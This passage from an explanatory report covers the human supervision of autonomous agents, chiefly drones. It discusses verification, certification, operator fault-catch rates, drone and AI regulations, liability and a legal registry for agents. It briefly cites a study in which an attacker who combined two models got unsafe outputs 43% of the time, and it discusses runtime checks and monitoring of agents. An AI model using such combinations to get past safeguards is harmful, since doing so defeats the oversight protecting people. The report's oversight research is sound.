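*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) calculates probabilities, including for the agent's exchanges with people. Its theorem holds only if both the human communication and the surroundings fit a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. An operator who gets tired during a shift fits this model only if the state includes her tiredness, which someone would have to measure.

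Language-model agents are harder to verify because they have no separate list of beliefs and no fixed library of plans to explore. Richard and colleagues describe designs that avoid this problem by verifying an explicit policy on what the agent may do, then checking each proposed action against it during operation. This gives assurance that the agent stays within the policy, but not that it chooses sensibly among the actions the policy allows.

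### Certification and safety cases

Since no single method covers everything, somebody has to decide which evidence suits which part of the system. Fisher and colleagues proposed in 2020 that certification, the decision by an independent body that a system complies with the regulations, should treat three layers separately:

| Layer | Example for the drone | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions: fast responses to the surroundings | Holding its position in a gust | Simulation, testing and proofs about the flight controls |
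| Rules: what to do in normal situations | Staying inside the fence | Model checking |
| Principles: what to do when the rules don't fit | Leaving the fence to avoid crashing on people | A proof of its priorities if the program states them, otherwise test scenarios |

The division is useful because handling a gust of wind and making a moral choice need different tests. The principles layer is the least developed. Engineers can prove that a drone prioritises protecting people over fences, but a regulator must first decide when breaking a rule is acceptable, and existing regulations mostly leave that to human judgement. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation. Rueß similarly complained in 2022 that safety engineering still assumed predictable systems in well-defined surroundings, usually with a person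 as the last fallback.

Standards bodies have since filled some of these gaps. In a survey of road vehicle standards, Salako and Muhammad explain that ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components. Under ISO 26262, assessors rate each hazard partly by its controllability, meaning how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. An assessor who gives a hazard a mild rating because the driver would step in is assuming that drivers catch a high share of failures, often without having measured that share.

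Another standard, UL 4600, helps assessors examine a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Richard and colleagues divide such a case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. The power station might claim that its drone will come dangerously close to a tower less than once per 10,000 hours, and offer 30,000 test hours as evidence. It would then have to argue that the test conditions represent those at the site. If the tests took place in an open field in July, the case may be poor even if the evidence is excellent.

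Aviation regulators are writing rules for components that learn from data. EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that acts under human oversight, and advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. The agency published its first proposed rules in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, these rules cover systems that assist or cooperate with people, and as of September 2026 EASA had yet to publish its responses to public comments. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's guidance on advanced automation, published in June 2026, is still a draft. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has been aiming to publish ED-324, its standard for machine-learned components, at the end of 2026. In October 2025, AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, reported that no regulator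 had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation.

EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is the right question, but an applicant needs a way to answer it with evidence.

### Measuring supervisability

In an August 2026 study of agents for military command, Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, which fall into four groups. Testers assume that they can specify what the system may do, that it stays the same after the test, that results for its parts carry over to the whole, and that people can supervise it. Agents weaken all eight of these assumptions. For example, they cite an experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3% of malicious requests,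 but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43% of the time.

For the first three groups, the study proposes ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support. A company could claim that an agent is fit for one defined role, that software checks its most consequential actions, and that its behaviour varies between runs by no more than a stated amount. It could also keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested and periodically compare how the copy and the agent in use respond to the same inputs. Approval would expire under stated conditions, and a named person or body would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. Narrow claims with an expiry date are more honest than one broad claim that the agent is safe, though the study acknowledges that many of the methods are new and untested in command systems.

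The study makes no such claims about supervisability, which it calls the largest gap. According to the study, effective supervision requires an operator who understands the system's state and limits, has the authority and time to intervene, and isn't watching too many things at once. Measuring supervisability requires experiments on people, which the study did not cover. It also requires a stable agent, because judging whether an operator trusts an agent too much depends on knowing how reliable the agent is.

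Approval records are poor evidence of reliability because they don't show whether operators approved out of justified trust or fatigue. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when and why operators reject a recommendation, which helps but misses the erroneous recommendations that nobody rejected.

Inserting known faults measures the operator's catch rate more directly. If she catches 29 out of 29 in time, her employer can be 95% confident that her catch rate is above 90% for faults of that kind. If she misses one, she has to catch 45 out of 46 to support the same claim. To show a catch rate above 99% with the same confidence, she would have to catch about 300 in a row.

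Those numbers are much easier to reach than 30,000 flight hours, but inserting faults can change how the operator behaves. An operator who meets a fault every hour stays alert for the next one, whereas the drone's real errors come once per 1,000 hours, so the test will overstate how well she does on an ordinary day. Spacing the faults more realistically avoids this but takes far longer. A company with 50 operators, each working 1,500 hours a year, could insert one fault per 500 hours and get 150 results a year. The power station has only one operator, so at the same spacing it would get three results a year and need almost ten years to reach 29.

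## What the law asks of operators and who answers for harm

The main rules for supervised machines name a person or company and list what they must be able to do. None sets a minimum share of machine errors that operators must catch. The employer has to work out whether anyone can meet the requirements.

### American drone rules

If the power station is in the United States and its drone weighs less than 55 pounds, the rules in force are in eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). They make the remote pilot "directly responsible" for the flight and give her the final say over it. She must be able to direct the drone well enough to keep it within the rules, and she must ensure that it would pose no undue hazard if she lost control for any reason. She must also be able to see it without binoculars throughout the flight, though an observer may do the watching.

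None of these rules require the pilot to steer by hand, so an agent may choose the route as long as she can redirect it. The rules set no specific time limit for redirecting it. The closest they come is requiring that, when an unlicensed person is flying, the licensed pilot in charge be able to take direct control immediately.

The rules are much stricter about how many aircraft a pilot may operate. The limit is one at a time, so the team of ten that the fan-out formula allowed would be illegal without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

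The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Manna, a drone delivery company, lets one pilot operate up to ten drones until the end of August 2029. The waiver requires each drone to have a separate system that can end its flight safely if the command system fails, and Manna must check this system and the geofence before every flight. The control station must alert the pilot when a drone performs badly, leaves its permitted area or loses its link. A fault in one drone must not endanger the others.

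The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline, another delivery company, also allows ten drones per pilot. But it requires enough observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each drone, and it bars anyone not taking part from the area. Zipline therefore needs more staff than one pilot for every ten drones.

Each of the two waivers names a Responsible Person who answers to the FAA for safety, but neither waives the rule that makes the pilot directly responsible too. A pilot flying ten drones is as responsible for each as she would be for a single drone, but she can give each only a tenth of her attention.

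On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed a different arrangement, called Part 108, for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. In *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, Nilsson (2025) describes the proposal as moving responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. A company could not assign a coordinator more drones than she can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions.

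The proposal sets no limit on how many drones one coordinator may supervise, but the manufacturer's manual would have to state one, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. Under the simpler permits, a company could fly at most 25 drones for surveying or 100 for deliveries, but these limits apply to the fleet, not to each coordinator. Coordinators would need five hours of supervised experience with the drone model and could work no more than 50 hours a week.

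Basing the ratio on emergencies is sensible because that is when several drones are likely to need help at once. The manufacturer is a doubtful choice to set the ratio, though, because it knows the drone well but not the site, and it benefits from a high ratio, which makes its drones cheaper to run and easier to sell.

The FAA received over 3,000 comments on its proposed Part 108 rule. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports the objection that coordinators would give only high-level commands, which would remove human intervention as a safety backstop. This is a good argument for letting companies with skilled pilots keep manual control, but a weaker one for requiring it everywhere, because a coordinator who rarely flies by hand would probably do it badly in an emergency.

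The FAA had not published the final rule as of 3 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the legal deadline as 7 December and says that the White House office that reviews regulations has had the rule since 10 July. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the Transportation Department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, says the final version will be very close to what is already public. Until the final rule takes effect, the power station has to follow the one-aircraft rule or apply for a waiver.

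### Rules for AI systems, cars and ships

Other rules divide the work differently. In the table, a provider is a company that supplies an AI system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

| Rule | What people must be able to do | How quickly | For how many machines | Who is responsible when nobody is steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely | No fixed time | No fixed number | The provider for making oversight possible, the deployer for assigning competent people |
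| Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving | Approve manoeuvres that the car proposes, and deactivate it | Without undue delay after the car signals | No fixed number | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Take over on request, if the car needs a person on board | Within a period long enough to prepare | One car for a person on board | The company authorised for the self-driving system, joined by a licensed operator if nobody on board is in charge |
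| Principles for autonomous ships | Intervene when necessary, possibly from shore | No fixed time | No fixed number | A human master |

The EU's article covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would include an agent that works as a safety component in electricity supply. It probably would not cover the camera drone, because the Act leaves drones and cars mostly to their own safety laws. The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. That is worth doing, but an operator who knows about the bias can still lose concentration after half an hour. The article sets a staffing number only for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

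The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as electricity supply, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so a deployer can't rely on the original dates.

German law calls the person who oversees a driverless car remotely a technical supervisor. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously, and the car must be able to stop safely by itself if it loses the connection. It also must not carry out a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. The robotaxi companies that answered Senator Markey promised much the same safeguards, but German law requires them. The supervisor is liable for their own mistakes under ordinary fault rules, while the keeper's insurance pays victims whether or not anyone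 was at fault.

Britain goes further in protecting the person on board, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, she can't be prosecuted for how it drives. Her immunity continues for a period after the car asks her to take over, and the car must be able to cope safely if she doesn't respond. The length of that period matters because the measurements of takeover times show that a distracted driver may have the wheel in her hands well before she knows what is around her. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

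A working group of the International Maritime Organization agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who need not be on board. The Organization scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in May 2026 and aims to have a binding code in force in 2032.

Most of these rules use phrases such as "without undue delay" instead of the number an engineer would want, because eight seconds may be plenty for a ship and far too long for a car. As a result, a court may have to decide after an accident, when the right response looks more obvious than it did on the operator's screen, whether she acted quickly enough.

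### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the risk that a person with little control over an automated system will take the blame when it fails. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system and the companies behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a panel light led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close. The operators then made the wrong decision to cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the early blame fell on them, even though the display had misled them about the most important fact, that the valve was still open.

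The same could easily happen to a pilot with ten drones. Suppose two of them lose their links at once. While she deals with the first, the second drifts over the car park and injures someone. The log shows that an alert for the second drone was on her screen for 20 seconds, and an investigator who reads only that part will conclude that she ignored it.

Elish claims that people misplace responsibility, not that operators are always innocent. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator and found no basis for charging Uber, although crash investigators faulted both. It was fair to hold the operator partly responsible, but harder to justify bringing criminal charges only against her. Cases like these show that crumple zones exist, but not how common they are.

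Regulators can unintentionally make operators responsible for decisions they don't really control. Grosvenor and colleagues note that the FAA began using an AI system for managing airspace in September 2026, and that air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Holding controllers responsible is reasonable if they can check the system's output and have time to reject it. If traffic grows until they can't, the same rule would leave them responsible for decisions they no longer really make.

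### Whether a supervisor can be responsible

Elish's concern rests on the idea that it is unfair to blame someone for harm they could not have prevented. To prevent harm, a supervisor needs advance knowledge of it, time to act, and the power to change what the machine does. Supervisors of fast or complex agents often lack at least one of these, so in those cases they don't deserve the blame.

The third step is an empirical claim, and experiments on monitoring and takeover give it considerable support. The first step is the weak one because it covers only the last few seconds. A pilot who can't save the second drone may still have chosen that morning to fly ten drones in a gale, or to switch off an alarm that annoyed her, when she had the knowledge, time and power to decide otherwise.

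Looking further back also brings in more people. The manager who set the ratio and the engineers who chose the alarm sound had months to think about their decisions. If responsibility depends on knowledge, time and power, much of it belongs to them.

Defenders of making one named person responsible reply that this is useful even when the person can't control every outcome. When nobody in particular is responsible, everyone can assume that somebody else has checked the alarms. A person who knows she will have to answer for an accident has a strong reason to ask for better displays and fewer drones, and her employer has to take the request seriously because nobody else will accept responsibility.

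The argument for holding a supervisor answerable is convincing only if she can get what she asks for. A Responsible Person who can ground the fleet has influence over how the company designs its supervision, but a pilot on an hourly wage may have none. Making that pilot answerable mostly gives her a reason to leave the job. The proposed American rule is better than the present one in this respect, as long as companies appoint supervisors with enough authority to refuse a flight.

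Punishment should require fault, but compensation need not, because an injured worker has medical bills whoever was at fault. Under Germany's rule, the victim can receive compensation without anyone having to settle what the technical supervisor could have done.

### Making companies liable

The usual alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its machine causes even if nobody proves it was careless. The best argument for it is that companies make the decisions that most affect safety. Suppose an extra supervisor would cost a drone company $100,000 a year and prevent an average of $150,000 a year in injuries. Hiring her saves the company money if it always pays for injuries. But if it pays only when victims prove fault, and they can do so 30% of the time, hiring her reduces its expected payments by $45,000 a year, so it has a financial reason not to.

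It is hard to decide whether the manufacturer or the operating company should pay when a drone causes harm. The manufacturer can fix the drone's software, but the operating company decides where and in what weather the drones fly, and how many each person supervises. The operating company would have little reason to staff its control room properly if only the manufacturer were liable, but if it alone were liable, it would pay for faults it can neither see nor repair. Letting the victim claim from either company, and then having the two divide the bill according to what each controlled, avoids both problems, though it will produce a lot of litigation between companies.

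The EU has strengthened manufacturers' liability. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider any ability it has to keep learning after its sale. The directive protects people more than businesses. A worker hit by a defective drone could claim against its manufacturer, but the power station could not use the directive to recover the cost of a damaged tower.

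A company cannot easily escape liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. Blycha and colleagues explain that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. They also cite a 2024 Canadian case in which an airline unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The extent of developers' duty to the public is still in dispute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

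The main argument against strict liability is that it could keep useful machines out of use. Blycha and colleagues warn that this will happen if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Sometimes that would be a loss, but if no insurer will cover a fleet of drones over a busy street at a price the company can afford, the fleet may be too dangerous to fly there.

### Licensing the operator

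Liability takes effect after somebody has been hurt, whereas a licensing system lets a regulator inspect a company beforehand and stop it from operating if its supervision is poor. Britain's Act will require a licensed operator for cars with nobody in charge on board, which will have to detect and deal with problems during the journey. Under the American proposal, companies that fly larger fleets or heavier drones would need an operating certificate and a formal system for managing safety.

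Licensing also ensures there is always an organisation to hold responsible, even when a dozen remote workers have advised the same car. But it is expensive, and DLA Piper reports complaints that the American requirements suit large companies and would burden small operators and public safety agencies. Drone companies and infrastructure operators also objected that the FAA would judge risk mainly by population density, even at sites where access controls and parachutes greatly reduce the danger. A regulator could address both complaints by requiring less of a company that flies one drone inside a fence. Licensing is unrealistic for most software, though, because a regulator could hardly license everyone who runs a coding agent.

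### Building legal limits into the agents

The November 2026 proposal by Blycha and colleagues addresses agents that act across many companies. Existing protocols can verify an agent's identity and its permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to authorise what it is doing. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal attribution gap".

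Their remedy is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry would list each agent and tie it to at least one identified person or company. Each agent would also be cryptographically bound to a legal document that software can evaluate. When the agent acted, the software would check the act against this document and the law then in force. Withdrawing the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch".

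For the power station, the document might name the site manager, allow flights inside the fence and forbid flights over people. After an accident, nobody would have to work out from emails who had authorised the drone to be there. The check would also run as fast as the agent acts, whereas a court may take years. These advantages are especially useful when an agent from one company hires an agent from another.

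The first difficulty is the wording of the law. Software can check whether the drone is inside the fence, but a phrase like "undue hazard" requires judgement, and a program that misapplies it will do so every time. The system also can't govern unregistered agents, which may well include the most dangerous ones. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the framework among the limits of their design, and practical testing among the open questions.

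Registration could also make the moral crumple zone worse. A registry can show within seconds which manager was responsible for an agent, but not whether she understood what the agent was doing or had time to stop it. If courts treated the entry as enough to establish fault, a company could register its agents to a junior employee and let her take the blame.
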